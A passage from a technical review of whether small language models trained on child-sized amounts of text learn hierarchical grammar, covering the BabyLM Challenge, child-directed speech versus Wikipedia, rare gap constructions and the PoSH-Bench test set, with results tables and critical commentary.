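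But the proportions of sentence types that matter in the artificial grammar don't carry over to natural text. In the mixture where centre-embedded sentences made up 1% of the copied statements, they were 0.5% of all the training examples, and the models consistently learned the linear rule. In Mueller and colleagues' sample of web text, about 0.45% of sentences had both an auxiliary and a relative clause on the subject. The share of all centre-embedded sentences is higher, since many have no auxiliary, but they are still a small minority. Most models pretrained on such text nevertheless favoured the hierarchical rule.

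Natural text may make up for this with variety. It has far more than 50 sentence structures, and many other constructions show that words group into phrases. Ahuja and colleagues think greater variety may explain why next-word prediction worked better on German questions than on English ones. Meaning also limits which noun can go with which verb. But natural text has many more surface cues for a model to exploit, whereas a handful of plausible rules account for most behaviour in the artificial grammar.

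The artificial experiments are therefore better evidence about what can affect a model's choice of rule than about how much data a model or a child needs. Qin and colleagues go further and relate their results to a theory that children can learn English syntax from sentences with no more than one clause embedded in another. Their models learned the hierarchical rule for questions from such sentences, but a child also hears intonation, knows what people are talking about and may hear some of the questions that the experiment leaves out.

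## The BabyLM Challenge

Linguists and computer scientists launched the BabyLM Challenge in 2023 as a yearly competition to train the best language model on no more than 100 million words. This limit places its models between the question-forming models, which learned from a 72-word vocabulary, and most pretrained models, which have processed far more text than any child hears.

The limit reflects how much language children experience. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate of 2 to 7 million words a year, or 24 to 84 million by age 12. The organisers rounded this up. By comparison, Meta trained its 2023 model Llama 2 on about 2 trillion tokens.

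### Two claims about small data

The organisers wanted language models to provide better evidence about how children learn language. *Bigger is not always better* (Wilcox, Hu and colleagues, 2025) argues that a model can count against the argument from the poverty of the stimulus only if it has no crucial advantage over a child. A model trained on trillions of words may have seen direct evidence for almost any rule. Its training data may even include linguistics textbooks that discuss the test sentences.

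There was also an older idea that simple input helps a learner. In 1993 Jeffrey Elman reported that a small recurrent network learned to handle embedded clauses only if it began with simple sentences or a restricted memory. Child-directed speech has a small vocabulary and simple constructions, so it might help children in a similar way. Rohde and Plaut found no benefit when they used more realistic data in 1999, and holding back complex sentences sometimes made learning worse. Mueller and Linzen's later success in pretraining T5 on child-directed speech made the idea look promising again.

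The BabyLM Challenge has produced plenty of evidence on whether a model can learn grammar well from a child's amount of text, but much less on whether small or child-like data makes a model rely on structural rules rather than surface heuristics. The first claim could be true without the second, because a model that distinguishes grammatical from ungrammatical sentences might still rely on a surface cue whenever it fits the data as well as a structural rule does.

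### Tracks, corpus and tests

*Call for Papers* (Warstadt, Choshen and colleagues, 2023) announced three tracks. Strict-Small allowed 10 million words and Strict allowed 100 million, both from a corpus supplied by the organisers. Loose also allowed 100 million words, but participants could choose their own text and add other material, such as images or music. The 2025 edition had a track for models that learn from text and images, and a new one for models that interact with a larger "teacher" model.

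The organisers have made the corpus more child-like over time. The table gives the amount from each source in millions of words.

| Source | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Child-directed speech from CHILDES | 4.2 | 29 |
| Children's books | 8.8 | 26 |
| Film and television subtitles | 31.3 | 20 |
| Simple English Wikipedia | 14.7 | 15 |
| Conversations between adults | 9.3 | 9 |
| Subtitles of educational videos | 10.2 | – |
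| Ordinary Wikipedia | 10.1 | – |
| Other books | 9.5 | – |

At first, participants could train on the corpus as many times as they liked. Since 2025, a model may process at most 100 million words in Strict-Small and a billion in the other tracks, counting repetitions, which allows ten passes through a full-sized corpus. In *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) justify the limit on the grounds that children don't hear the same input hundreds of times, and that the 2024 results had shown that extra passes raise scores, which favours teams with more computing power.

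The 2023 tests included BLiMP's minimal pairs, a supplement of new pairs about questions and dialogue, and language-understanding tasks from GLUE and SuperGLUE, for which participants fine-tuned their models. They also included the Mixed Signals Generalization Set (MSGS), which tests whether a model generalises from surface or grammatical features. The organisers withheld MSGS and the supplement until two weeks before the results deadline, so teams had little time to tune their models to them. The organisers also removed test items with words that were rare or absent in the 10-million-word corpus. This makes the tests fairer to small models, but the scores are not comparable with results on the full tests.

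### Near the scores of much larger models

The first edition drew 31 papers and 162 models. ELC-BERT, by Charpentier and Samuel (2023), in *Not all layers are equally as important*, won both Strict and Strict-Small. In an ordinary Transformer, the input to each layer is the plain sum of everything the earlier layers have produced. ELC-BERT learns how much of each earlier output to use:

h<sub>in</sub><sup>n</sup> = Σ<sub>i=0</sub><sup>n−1</sup> α<sub>i,n</sub> h<sub>out</sub><sup>i</sup>,

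where h<sub>in</sub><sup>n</sup> is the input to layer n, h<sub>out</sub><sup>i</sup> is the output of layer i, and the weights α<sub>i,n</sub> add up to 1 for each layer. Layer 0 holds the word vectors themselves.

The table compares it with the winner of the Loose track (Contextualizer), the organisers' best baseline (OPT) and two models with ordinary amounts of pretraining.

| Model | Pretraining text | BLiMP | Supplement | GLUE |
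|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 70 billion parameters | 2 trillion tokens | 84% | 75% | 84% |
| RoBERTa-base | about 30 billion words | 87% | 76% | 79% |
| ELC-BERT | 100 million words | 85% | 77% | 78% |
| Contextualizer | 100 million words | 86% | 63% | 73% |
| OPT | 100 million words | 75% | 68% | 70% |
| ELC-BERT | 10 million words | 80% | 67% | 74% |
| OPT | 10 million words | 63% | 53% | 62% |

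The best entries scored within about three points of people on BLiMP and matched a model trained on thousands of times more text. This strongly supports the first claim, but BLiMP is a limited test. Wilcox and colleagues note that the small models often write repetitive and sometimes nonsensical text, and that they follow instructions poorly.

One part of the supplement shows how word associations can mislead language models. After the question "Who mopped?", a model has to give "A doctor" more probability than "The tiles". The wrong answer is associated with mopping but doesn't say who did it. ELC-BERT trained on 100 million words chose correctly on 63% of such items, the same as Llama 2. It scored 85% on items where the wrong answer was less closely associated with the question. When trained on 10 million words, it scored 44% on the harder items, below the 50% expected from guessing.

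Repeated passes through the training data also contributed a lot to ELC-BERT's success. Charpentier and Samuel trained it for more than 450 passes through the large corpus and more than 2,000 through the small one. When Wilcox and colleagues retrained it on the large corpus for 20 passes, it scored 83% on BLiMP and 75% on GLUE but only 67% on the supplement, and it was no longer clearly better than other leading entries. It also did about as well as LTG-BERT, the earlier design it modifies, so the learned layer weights probably weren't the main reason it won.

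### Joining two training objectives

Charpentier and Samuel's GPT-BERT won the Strict and Strict-Small tracks of the 2024 challenge. It combines the next-word prediction of the GPT models with the blank-filling of BERT.

Take the sentence "The keys to the cabinet are here". For next-word prediction, the model sees "The keys to the" and has to predict "cabinet". For blank-filling, it sees the whole sentence with "cabinet" hidden, so "are here" can help too. BERT makes this prediction at the position of the blank, whereas GPT-BERT makes it one position earlier, at "the", exactly where it would make a next-word prediction. A single network can therefore learn from both kinds of example without a separate output layer for each. If a share r of the training is next-word prediction, the model on average minimises

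L = r L<sub>next</sub> + (1 − r) L<sub>blank</sub>,

where L<sub>next</sub> and L<sub>blank</sub> are the errors on the two tasks.

The organisers retrained GPT-BERT as a baseline for 2025, under the ten-pass limit and with r at about 6%, 50% and 94%. They scored entries separately on language tasks and on "human-likeness", which includes how well a model's predictions match people's reading times and the ages at which children learn words. All the GPT-BERT models in the table make predictions by filling in blanks.

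| Track | System | Language tasks | Human-likeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | Simple Diffusion (won on language tasks) | 58.4 | 12.6 |
| Strict | CLASS-IT (won on human-likeness) | 52.9 | 20.4 |
| Strict | GPT-BERT, 6% next-word | 63.0 | 18.5 |
| Strict | GPT-BERT, 50% next-word | 62.7 | 24.2 |
| Strict | GPT-BERT, 94% next-word | 62.0 | 22.5 |
| Strict | GPT-2 baseline | 55.4 | 17.1 |
| Strict-Small | AMLM-Hard-Decay (won on language tasks) | 58.3 | 8.4 |
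| Strict-Small | MoEP (won on human-likeness) | 53.2 | 31.5 |
| Strict-Small | GPT-BERT, 50% next-word | 57.3 | 13.4 |
| Strict-Small | GPT-2 baseline | 49.1 | 19.8 |

The best version of GPT-BERT beat the winner of the Strict track on both measures. The exact mix of objectives made little difference to scores on the language tasks, but every mix did much better than GPT-2, which only predicts the next word. GPT-BERT also has an improved architecture, so the second objective may not explain all of the improvement over GPT-2.

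The challenge's language tasks mostly measure how much a model has learned, whereas Ahuja and colleagues tested which of two rules a model learned when both fitted its training data. The success of blank-filling here therefore does not necessarily conflict with their finding that next-word prediction was the most reliable way to get small models to learn the hierarchical rule.

### Hand-made and model-driven curricula

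A curriculum presents training material in a planned order, usually from easy to hard. Curricula were the most popular approach in 2023, when 13 of the 31 teams tried one. Teams sorted sentences by length, word frequency, syntactic complexity or surprisal, or gradually enlarged the vocabulary or made the training task harder. Most of these curricula brought no consistent improvement. CLIMB, the most thorough attempt, varied the vocabulary, the order of the data and the training objective, but none of its curricula helped consistently.

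Wilcox and colleagues think these results agree with Rohde and Plaut's and give a reason to doubt that learners need child-directed speech. The second conclusion is weaker, because sorting a mixed corpus by sentence length is a crude imitation of how parents talk to children.

A curriculum can also adapt to what the model has already learned, as in AMLM, the adaptive masking method that won the 2025 Strict-Small track on language tasks. AMLM tracks which tokens the model predicts well and hides the difficult ones more often, whereas ordinary blank-filling hides words at random. If the model can nearly always fill in "the" but often misses "walrus", it gets more practice on "walrus", and the choice of words changes as the model improves. AMLM beat the best GPT-BERT baseline by only one point and scored very low on human-likeness. A close variant, AMLM-Hard, scored 58.0 on language tasks and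 26.7 on human-likeness, so adaptive masking doesn't have to make a model less human-like.

Other ideas taken from childhood have had mixed results:

- **Images and sound.** In 2023 adding images, music or audio to the text did not reliably help. In 2024 no entry with images beat the organisers' baselines, and the only one in 2025 scored below them.
- **Feedback.** In the winning entry of the 2025 interaction track, a small model completed stories and a Llama model scored them for coherence, readability and creativity. It scored 54.4 on the language tasks, just above the 54.1 of the interactive baseline and well below GPT-BERT trained on text alone.
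- **Learning where to divide words.** Most language models use a fixed list of word pieces, but children have to find the units of speech for themselves. For the 2026 edition, Meyer (2026), in *Subword Segmental BabyLMs*, built models that learn during training how to split words. With 100 million words, one of them averaged 53.7% on tests without fine-tuning, compared with 49.4% for a similar model with fixed pieces. With 10 million words, the same design made no difference. Both of Meyer's designs were less human-like than the ordinary baselines.

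The most successful methods have changed the architecture or the training objective, and few of them resemble anything in a child's experience. A recent example is *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (Gülbahar, Edman and Fraser, 2026). With little data, adding parameters to an ordinary Transformer soon leads to overfitting. A recursive Transformer instead passes the text through the same layer many times, which adds computation but hardly any parameters. When trained on 100 million words, a recursive model with 124 million parameters that used its layer 24 times beat an ordinary Transformer with 1.22 billion parameters on BLiMP, but did worse on a test of knowledge about concepts.

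### When a surface feature and a grammatical feature both fit

MSGS, a set of tasks introduced by Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues in 2020, is most directly relevant to the second claim. In one task, "The big dog barked" belongs to one class and "A dog barked" to the other, so a model could tell the classes apart by either the grammatical feature (the adjective) or the surface one (the word "the"). Each test sentence, such as "A big dog barked", has only one of these features.

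The score is the Matthews correlation between the model's answers and those of the grammatical rule:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

Under the grammatical rule, TP and TN are the numbers of sentences the model correctly puts in the positive and negative classes, and FP and FN are the numbers it wrongly puts in each. A model that always follows the grammatical rule scores 1, and one that always follows the surface rule scores −1. If a test has 50 sentences of each class and the model gets 40 of each right, the score is (1,600 − 100) / 2,500 = 0.6.

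The challenge used six ambiguous tasks, each pairing one of three grammatical features with one of two surface features. The grammatical features are the form of the main verb, the presence of an adjective, and the difference between verbs like "try" and verbs like "seem". The surface features are the presence of a particular word and the order of two words. The table shows the scores that Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues report.

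| Model | Pretraining text | Average score | Tasks with a positive score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 2 trillion tokens | −0.24 | 2 of 6 |
| RoBERTa-base | about 30 billion words | −0.37 | 2 of 6 |
| Contextualizer | 100 million words | 0.24 | 4 of 6 |
| ELC-BERT | 100 million words | 0.10 | 3 of 6 |
| Boot-BERT | 100 million words | −0.22 | 2 of 6 |
| McGill-BERT | 100 million words | −0.35 | 2 of 6 |
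| OPT | 100 million words | −0.39 | 2 of 6 |
| BabyStories | 100 million words | −0.71 | 0 of 6 |
| ELC-BERT | 10 million words | −0.01 | 3 of 6 |
| MLSM | 10 million words | −0.37 | 1 of 6 |
| OPT | 10 million words | −0.45 | 1 of 6 |
| McGill-BERT | 10 million words | −0.60 | 0 of 6 |

Most of these models preferred the surface feature. Even ELC-BERT's slight preference for grammar is doubtful, because the organisers scored only one set of answers from each system. When Charpentier and Samuel fine-tuned it with three random seeds and three learning rates, the version trained on 100 million words averaged −0.26 and the version trained on 10 million averaged −0.45. Scores for the 100-million-word version had a standard deviation of 0.5, so results varied widely between runs, much as they did when McCoy, Min and Linzen fine-tuned BERT 100 times.

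The averages also hide strong preferences in opposite directions, so a model doesn't have one general preference for structure or surface. In the tasks about the main verb, Boot-BERT scored 0.96 when the alternative was word order but −0.99 when it was the presence of a particular word. It could clearly detect the form of the main verb but didn't use it when an easier feature was available.

Contextualizer had the highest average. Its developers built training examples by combining each piece of text with pieces from other sources, 40 times over. Wilcox and colleagues suggest that this helps because seeing a phrase in many contexts shows that its words form a unit. That explanation would fit Moisio and colleagues' finding that models generalise better when trained on the same kind of phrase in different roles. However, no experiment has isolated this effect, and the score comes from a single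 submission.

### Does more text strengthen the preference for grammar?

In the 2020 experiments, RoBERTa models needed more than a billion words of pretraining before they preferred linguistic features to surface features overall. The challenge results also suggest that more text makes models rely less on surface features, but they do not show the same threshold. OPT, McGill-BERT and ELC-BERT all scored higher with 100 million words than with 10 million. The organisers' RoBERTa baselines barely changed, averaging −0.67 with 10 million words and −0.66 with 100 million, while the public RoBERTa, trained on about 30 billion, scored −0.37.

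The same public RoBERTa model favoured linguistic features in 2020, but its score here is clearly negative. The challenge used only six of the original 20 ambiguous tasks and removed sentences with rare words, and either change could have lowered the score. Contextualizer's 0.24 therefore does not show that it achieved with 100 million words what RoBERTa needed billions for, because RoBERTa did not achieve it on the challenge's tasks.

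These results don't suggest that training on less data makes a model prefer structure. Contextualizer and ELC-BERT did better than Llama 2, but other models trained on the same amount of text did much worse, so the difference must come from how their developers trained or designed them. The 2025 edition dropped MSGS, so its scores don't measure whether GPT-BERT or adaptive masking changes a model's preference for structure.

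### How far the organisers' conclusion holds

Wilcox and colleagues conclude that neural networks can learn robust generalisations about language from about as much text as a human encounters, though not yet by cognitively plausible means. They cite the BLiMP scores and a comparison between test sets as evidence. Some of BLiMP's sets and one part of the supplement test constructions that linguists have used in poverty-of-the-stimulus arguments, such as questions. On average, the entries did about as well on these as on the rest.

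They also use MSGS to argue that the models didn't get these scores by surface heuristics. Nearly all the leading entries had positive MSGS scores in the main results, including 0.47 for ELC-BERT, and Wilcox and colleagues take this as evidence that the models prefer structure. But those figures differ greatly from the scores on the six ambiguous tasks, probably because they also include five control tasks, in which only one feature fits the labels and a high score just means that the model can detect it. ELC-BERT scored 0.10 on the ambiguous tasks, and an average of about 0.91 on the controls would raise its overall score to 0.47. Similar control averages explain the figures for the other leading models. The main results therefore don't show that the models prefer structure.

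Wilcox and colleagues write that zero or negative scores would have suggested that the models did well on BLiMP and GLUE through surface generalisations. For BLiMP, this is too pessimistic, because a model can learn a grammatical rule and still not use it when an easier rule works in fine-tuning, as happened when BERT learned to use word overlap. The evidence that small models learn a good deal of English grammar is sound, but it is harder to justify calling that learning robust, since most of them used a surface feature instead of the grammatical one when both worked equally well in training.

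The other part of the conclusion, about implausible means, is well supported. A Transformer keeps every word of its context available, unlike a person with limited working memory. Even under the ten-pass limit, a model in the Strict track can process a billion words, more than ten times what a child hears by age 12. One feature of LTG-BERT does have a possible cognitive interpretation. The model represents a word's position separately from its content, which might make abstract roles such as "subject" easier to learn. But LTG-BERT has three other changes to the standard design, so it is hard to tell how much this one contributed to ELC-BERT's success.

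## Training on child-directed speech and testing rare constructions

The BabyLM Challenge limits how much text a model can learn from, but its corpus mixes child-directed speech with subtitles, books and simple encyclopaedia articles. The kind of text might matter even when the amount is fixed. Mueller and Linzen's results with T5 suggested that child-directed speech is especially effective. Adults use short sentences and common words with children, which could make structure easier to find. But short sentences rarely contain one clause inside another, and Qin and colleagues' models needed centre-embedded sentences to learn the hierarchical rule.

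### Learning questions from CHILDES

In *How poor is the stimulus?*, Yedetore, Linzen and colleagues (2023) trained Transformers and LSTMs on transcripts of what North American adults said to children. The training text had about 8.5 million words, slightly below the range of 10 to 33 million that American children hear by age three. The models predicted new child-directed text better than a 5-gram model did. They also did well on most of Zorro, a set of minimal pairs that uses words common in speech to children.

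For their first test of yes/no questions, Yedetore and colleagues started with statements like "The dog who has seen a boy did try". They made six questions from each statement by varying which auxiliary they put at the front and which one they deleted from its original position.

| Auxiliary at the front | First one deleted | Main one deleted | Neither deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Has the dog who seen a boy did try? | Has the dog who has seen a boy try? | Has the dog who has seen a boy did try? |
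| Main | Did the dog who seen a boy did try? | Did the dog who has seen a boy try? | Did the dog who has seen a boy did try? |

The correct question is the middle one in the bottom row. A model's choice was the question to which it gave the highest probability per word, and both kinds of model chose the correct question second-least often. They most often chose the question above it, which puts the first auxiliary at the front but deletes the main one. Two of the six questions, the correct one and the one to its right, need only the hierarchical rule for choosing an auxiliary. Together they made up 27% of the Transformers' choices, compared with the 33% expected from random choice.

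This test never shows the model the original statement. The preferred question also uses "has" twice, so a tendency to repeat words may explain part of the preference. A second experiment avoided this problem by training models to turn statements into questions, using 10,870 pairs from CHILDES. On new pairs of the same kind, the models nearly always got the first word of the question right. When the statement had a relative clause on its subject, they chose the first auxiliary more often than the main-clause auxiliary.

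Some of the models first learned next-word prediction on the whole CHILDES corpus, which could have given them indirect evidence from other constructions. This pretraining made hierarchical answers slightly more common in LSTMs and less common in Transformers.

The linear rule describes only part of what the models learned. With some pairs of auxiliaries, they usually began the question with the same auxiliary regardless of its position in the statement. With others, they usually began with an auxiliary that wasn't in the statement. Few accounts of how children learn questions cover rules tied to particular words, but a general-purpose learner may well learn them.

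Yedetore and colleagues think their results favour the view that learners need a hierarchical bias. They argue that if child-directed speech contained clear evidence for the hierarchical rule, the best general-purpose learners of text would probably have used it. However, they stopped training soon after the error on held-out text stopped falling, and Murty and colleagues later found that models can switch to the hierarchical rule after that point. Longer training might not have helped, because models tend to overfit such small corpora. But the experiment does not establish whether the models failed to learn the rule because of the speech or because of the training procedure.

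### Questions with two gaps

Some constructions are so rare that a model might not learn them even from a large corpus. *Large Language Models and the Argument from the Poverty of the Stimulus* (Lan, Chemla and Katzir, 2024) studies two that involve question words. Linguists call a word like "who" a filler, and they call the empty position it belongs to a gap. In "I know who you talked with yesterday", the gap comes after "with".

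A filler normally can't belong to a gap inside certain phrases, such as the subject of a clause, which linguists call islands. "I know who John's talking to is going to annoy you soon" is ungrammatical because the gap after "to" is inside the subject "John's talking to". Removing "you" creates a second gap after "annoy" and makes the sentence grammatical. The gap in the subject is then called a parasitic gap, because it depends on the other one. Across-the-board movement is similar, but the two gaps are in phrases joined by "and". "I know who John met recently and is going to annoy soon" is grammatical, but adding "you" after "annoy" makes it ungrammatical.

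Wilcox, Futrell and Levy had argued that neural networks learn islands from text, which would undermine the argument from the poverty of the stimulus for this part of grammar. Lan and colleagues tested whether that success extends to the two harder constructions. They used Yedetore and colleagues' CHILDES models, two models trained on 90 million tokens of Wikipedia (about eight years of a child's input), and the much larger GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-J. For thousands of sentences, they compared the surprisal S of the two ways to continue after "annoy":

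Δ = S("you") − S("soon").

A positive Δ means that the model favours the gap. Among sentences with a filler, GPT-3 favoured the gap in 40.9% of parasitic-gap cases and 71.6% of across-the-board cases. No other model scored above 18.1% on the first or 30.1% on the second.

These scores are hard to interpret because "you" is a common word that often follows a verb. Lan and colleagues therefore also measured Δ in sentences without a filler, such as "I know that John's talking to Mary is going to annoy you soon", and counted a success whenever the filler increased Δ. By this measure, only GPT-3 and GPT-J did convincingly well, and they had been trained on the equivalent of more than 10,000 years of a child's input.

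Lan and colleagues added 200 example sentences to the Wikipedia Transformer's training data and retrained it to test whether the failures were due to the models or the training text.

| Construction | Measure | Wikipedia only | With added examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parasitic gap | Favours the gap | 1.3% | 5.3% |
| Parasitic gap | Filler increases Δ | 14.4% | 65.5% |
| Across-the-board | Favours the gap | 13.7% | 35.8% |
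| Across-the-board | Filler increases Δ | 56.7% | 97.2% |

They tentatively conclude that the original training text was too poor. The added sentences were simpler than the test sentences but similar to them. For example, the added sentence "I know who John's praising of amused lately" begins and ends much like the test sentences, so the model may have learned a sentence pattern. They also retrained with only one random seed.

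The 14.4% score is well below the 50% or so expected if the filler had no systematic effect, so "who" made the model less likely to predict a second gap. The model had probably learned to match each filler with only one gap, and "who" was already matched with the gap after "talking to". That rule works for nearly all English sentences but fails on parasitic gaps, so it is a shortcut, though it may involve a good deal of structure.

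Larger models have since done better. *Grammaticality Judgments in Humans and Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT-4's judgements of parasitic gaps were almost perfect in English and strong in Norwegian. This shows that a language model can handle the construction, but not that it could learn to do so from the amount of language a child hears.

### Child-directed speech against Wikipedia

The best-known evidence for training on child-directed speech comes from Huebner and colleagues (2021). Their BabyBERTa, trained on about 5 million words of it, performed nearly as well as a RoBERTa trained on 30 billion words of other text. *Child-Directed Language Does Not Consistently Boost Syntax Learning in Language Models* (Padovani, Jumelet and colleagues, 2025) tests how general this advantage is by training small Transformers on equal amounts of child-directed speech from CHILDES and text from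 Wikipedia. It covers three languages, with corpora of 2.3 to 4.3 million words. In the table, CLAMS is a set of minimal pairs for subject-verb agreement.

| Test | Next-word, CHILDES | Next-word, Wikipedia | Blank-filling, CHILDES | Blank-filling, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLiMP | 61% | 61% | 59% | 59% |
| Zorro | 76% | 69% | 66% | 67% |
| CLAMS, English | 60% | 71% | 57% | 63% |
| CLAMS, French | 64% | 80% | 59% | 69% |
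| CLAMS, German | 69% | 81% | 70% | 75% |

Training on CHILDES gave a clear advantage only to the next-word models on Zorro. Some of that advantage came from test items about questions, and questions make up 40% of the English CHILDES sentences. Models trained on Wikipedia did better on agreement every time.

The agreement results could have depended on vocabulary, because a word that is common in one corpus may be rare or missing in the other. Padovani and colleagues therefore wrote new pairs with nouns and verbs that occur in both corpora, choosing from ten frequency bands. They kept the verb fixed and changed the subject, as in "the farmer next to the guards arrives" and "the farmers next to the guards arrives". The next-word models trained on Wikipedia still scored higher than those trained on CHILDES in all three languages. In English, the Wikipedia models scored 72% on words chosen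 by their frequency in CHILDES and 75% on words chosen by their frequency in Wikipedia, while the CHILDES models scored 63% on both.

One possible reason is that the Wikipedia text was more varied. English Wikipedia sentences averaged 25 words and CHILDES sentences 6, and Wikipedia had about two and a half times as many different three-word sequences in the same amount of text. In the experiments with artificial questions and with COGS, varied structures helped models learn general rules. Padovani and colleagues also found that models whose preferences depended less on word frequency tended to be more accurate, but the correlation was weak (r = −0.34, p = 0.10).

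Child-directed speech may be more useful for learning what words mean. In a follow-up on verb meanings, *Is Child-Directed Language Optimized for Word Learning?*, Padovani, Jumelet and colleagues (2026) disrupted the syntax of the training text. This harmed learning in every case, but less in models trained on speech than in those trained on writing. Speech between adults reduced the harm about as much as speech to children did, so the benefit may come from spoken language in general.

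### PoSH-Bench

Yedetore et al., Lan et al. and Padovani et al. each tested different constructions, so their results are hard to compare. Yang et al. built PoSH-Bench, a test set of 4,500 minimal pairs covering four phenomena, to assess the poverty of the stimulus.

| Phenomenon | Grammatical | Ungrammatical |
|---|---|---|
| Question formation | Will the woman who did hit the ball leave? | Did the woman who hit the ball will leave? |
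| Islands | What did Ruth who helped the girl like? | What did Ruth who helped like the girl? |
| Binding | The boy said the girl likes herself. | The boy said the girl likes himself. |
| "Wanna" | When do you wanna laugh? | Who do you wanna laugh? |

Binding determines what a word like "herself" can refer to. The word needs an antecedent in its own clause, and the antecedent can't be inside a larger noun phrase, so in "the girl's dad likes himself", "himself" can refer only to the dad. "Want to" can't contract to "wanna" when the question word is the understood subject of the next verb, so "Who do you want to laugh?" is grammatical, but "Who do you wanna laugh?" is not.

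Yang and colleagues trained Transformers on 10, 30, 50 and 100 million words. The first three sizes match low, middle and high estimates of how many words a child has heard by age five. About three quarters of the text at those sizes is transcribed speech, but much of that speech comes from subtitles and adult conversation. CHILDES supplies 4 million words of the smallest corpus and 9 million of the 50-million-word corpus. The largest corpus is mostly written text. For comparison, they also trained models on Wikipedia corpora of the same sizes.

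Yang and colleagues also varied the direct evidence. Evidence can be positive, showing that a sentence is grammatical, or negative, such as a correction. Children get few corrections, so the dispute is mainly about positive evidence. For question formation, they removed every question with a relative clause on its subject. For binding, they removed every sentence in which at least two nouns or pronouns came before a word like "herself". A matching corpus kept these sentences at their natural rate. The other two phenomena had no direct positive evidence that they could identify and remove. The table gives the Transformers' accuracy, averaged over three seeds, where chance is 50%.

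| Phenomenon | Training text | 10M | 30M | 50M | 100M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question formation | Child-like, evidence removed | 55.7% | 54.7% | 53.8% | – |
| | Child-like, evidence kept | 55.0% | 53.3% | 54.1% | 51.9% |
| | Wikipedia | 61.0% | 59.2% | 58.7% | 60.4% |
| Islands | Child-like, evidence removed | 68.2% | 72.0% | 72.2% | – |
| | Child-like, evidence kept | 67.9% | 78.9% | 76.2% | 81.5% |
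| | Wikipedia | 68.0% | 76.1% | 75.7% | 77.5% |
| Binding | Child-like, evidence removed | 52.8% | 57.6% | 65.1% | – |
| | Child-like, evidence kept | 53.4% | 57.3% | 62.1% | 73.1% |
| | Wikipedia | 45.7% | 63.1% | 61.7% | 60.7% |
| "Wanna" | Child-like, evidence removed | 77.7% | 70.1% | 84.9% | – |
| | Child-like, evidence kept | 64.9% | 61.5% | 75.2% | 92.1% |
| | Wikipedia | 25.6% | 52.4% | 51.4% | 65.7% |

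The Transformers scored above chance on all four phenomena after training on only 10 million words with the direct evidence removed. Yang and colleagues conclude that Transformers can learn hierarchical regularities from indirect evidence alone.

GPT-5.4, a recent OpenAI model, scored above 90% on all nine subcategories of the test, so a strong model can answer nearly all the items. Its scores aren't directly comparable with those in the table, because Yang and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 which of two sentences was grammatical, whereas for the small models they compared the sentences' perplexity, a measure of how improbable the words are according to the model.

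### What short word sequences can explain

Yang and colleagues also trained 5-gram models, which predict each word from the previous four. Such a model can't connect "Will" with "leave" in "Will the woman who did hit the ball leave?" Yet with 10 million words and the direct evidence removed, it scored 60.7% on question formation, against 55.7% for the Transformer. It also scored higher with 100 million words of child-like text (57.5% against 51.9%). The Transformer's 55.7% is therefore poor evidence of structural generalisation, even though it is significantly above chance.

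The Transformers didn't consistently follow the linear rule either. The wrong sentence in each pair is the one that rule produces, so a model that always followed it would score close to 0%. The test doesn't include the option that Yedetore and colleagues' models favoured most, which puts the first auxiliary at the front and deletes the main one. A score near 50% may just mean that the models had no consistent rule for these questions, as happened when Qin and colleagues left centre-embedded sentences out of their training data.

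The 5-gram model matched the Transformer on "wanna" too (77.4% against 77.7%). The two sentences in each "wanna" pair differ in their question word, so a model can choose correctly if it assigns "when" a higher probability than "who" in that context. The scores can also change greatly for reasons unrelated to grammar. With 50 million words, the 5-gram model scored 74.6% on "wanna" when the corpus lacked the direct evidence for the other phenomena and 5.8% when the corpus included it, although the two corpora differed in only about 0.3% of their sentences.

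Good scores on islands and binding partly reflect easy subcategories. One island subcategory compares "What did the girl see that he likes?" with the same sentence using "whether", a rarer word than "that". The Transformer scored 93.7% on these pairs after training on 10 million words, but a 5-gram model trained on one of the other corpora scored 100%. In binding, matching the reflexive pronoun to the nearest noun works for "The boy said the girl likes herself" but fails when a relative clause puts the wrong noun next to the verb, as in "the man who helped the girl likes himself". After 100 million words, the Transformer scored 91.1% on the subcategory with the first kind of sentence and only 55.1% on the one with the second. A nearest-noun rule would produce much the same pattern, since it also works for some sentences in the harder subcategory.

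The islands in sentences like the one about Ruth provide better evidence. A 5-gram model trained on 100 million words of child-like text scored 36.2% on them, and the Transformer scored 65.4%. This suggests the Transformer learned more than short word sequences. But when it was trained on 10 million words, with the direct evidence removed, it scored only 37.4%. The case for learning structure from very little text is therefore weaker than the overall averages suggest.

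### What removing the evidence changed

Removing direct evidence changed the Transformers' scores on question formation and binding by no more than three points at any size. For binding, this suggests that the models learned mostly from other sentences. It shows little about question formation, because the models didn't learn the hierarchical rule even with that evidence.

The filter may have had an unintended effect on islands. "What did Ruth who helped the girl like?" is a question with a relative clause on its subject, so the filter for question formation would remove sentences like it. Models did better on this kind of island at every size, by 6, 17 and 9 points, when Yang and colleagues kept the evidence in the training data. The results varied a lot between seeds, but they are consistent with direct examples helping.

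The same filter produced the estimate that 0.22% of the sentences are direct evidence about question formation. That figure is probably too high, because Yang and colleagues designed the filter to remove too much rather than too little. They checked 1,000 of the remaining questions that looked most likely to separate the two rules, and none did.

### Child-like text or Wikipedia?

In Yang and colleagues' results, Wikipedia scored higher than child-like text on question formation at every size, by about 4 to 9 points, although they write that child-like text worked better for binding, question formation and "wanna". Their statistical analysis doesn't support their claim about question formation either. Child-like text has an overall advantage of 0.27 in log-odds (the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer), but an adjustment of −0.26 for question formation cancels nearly all of it.

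Much of the overall advantage comes from "wanna", a word that rarely appears in Wikipedia. On average across the other three phenomena, with the direct evidence kept, child-like text was ahead by less than a point at 10 million words, behind at 30 and 50 million, and ahead by about 3 points at 100 million. These results are closer to Padovani and colleagues' comparison of CHILDES and Wikipedia than Yang and colleagues suggest. Each kind of text helps with the constructions it contains, and neither is better for grammar in general.

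Wikipedia's advantage on questions is surprising because its articles contain few of them. Its longer sentences may provide more indirect evidence through embedded clauses. That explanation needs a direct test, since even the 5-gram model scored 57.5% on questions after training on 10 million words of Wikipedia.

### Does this count against innate grammar?

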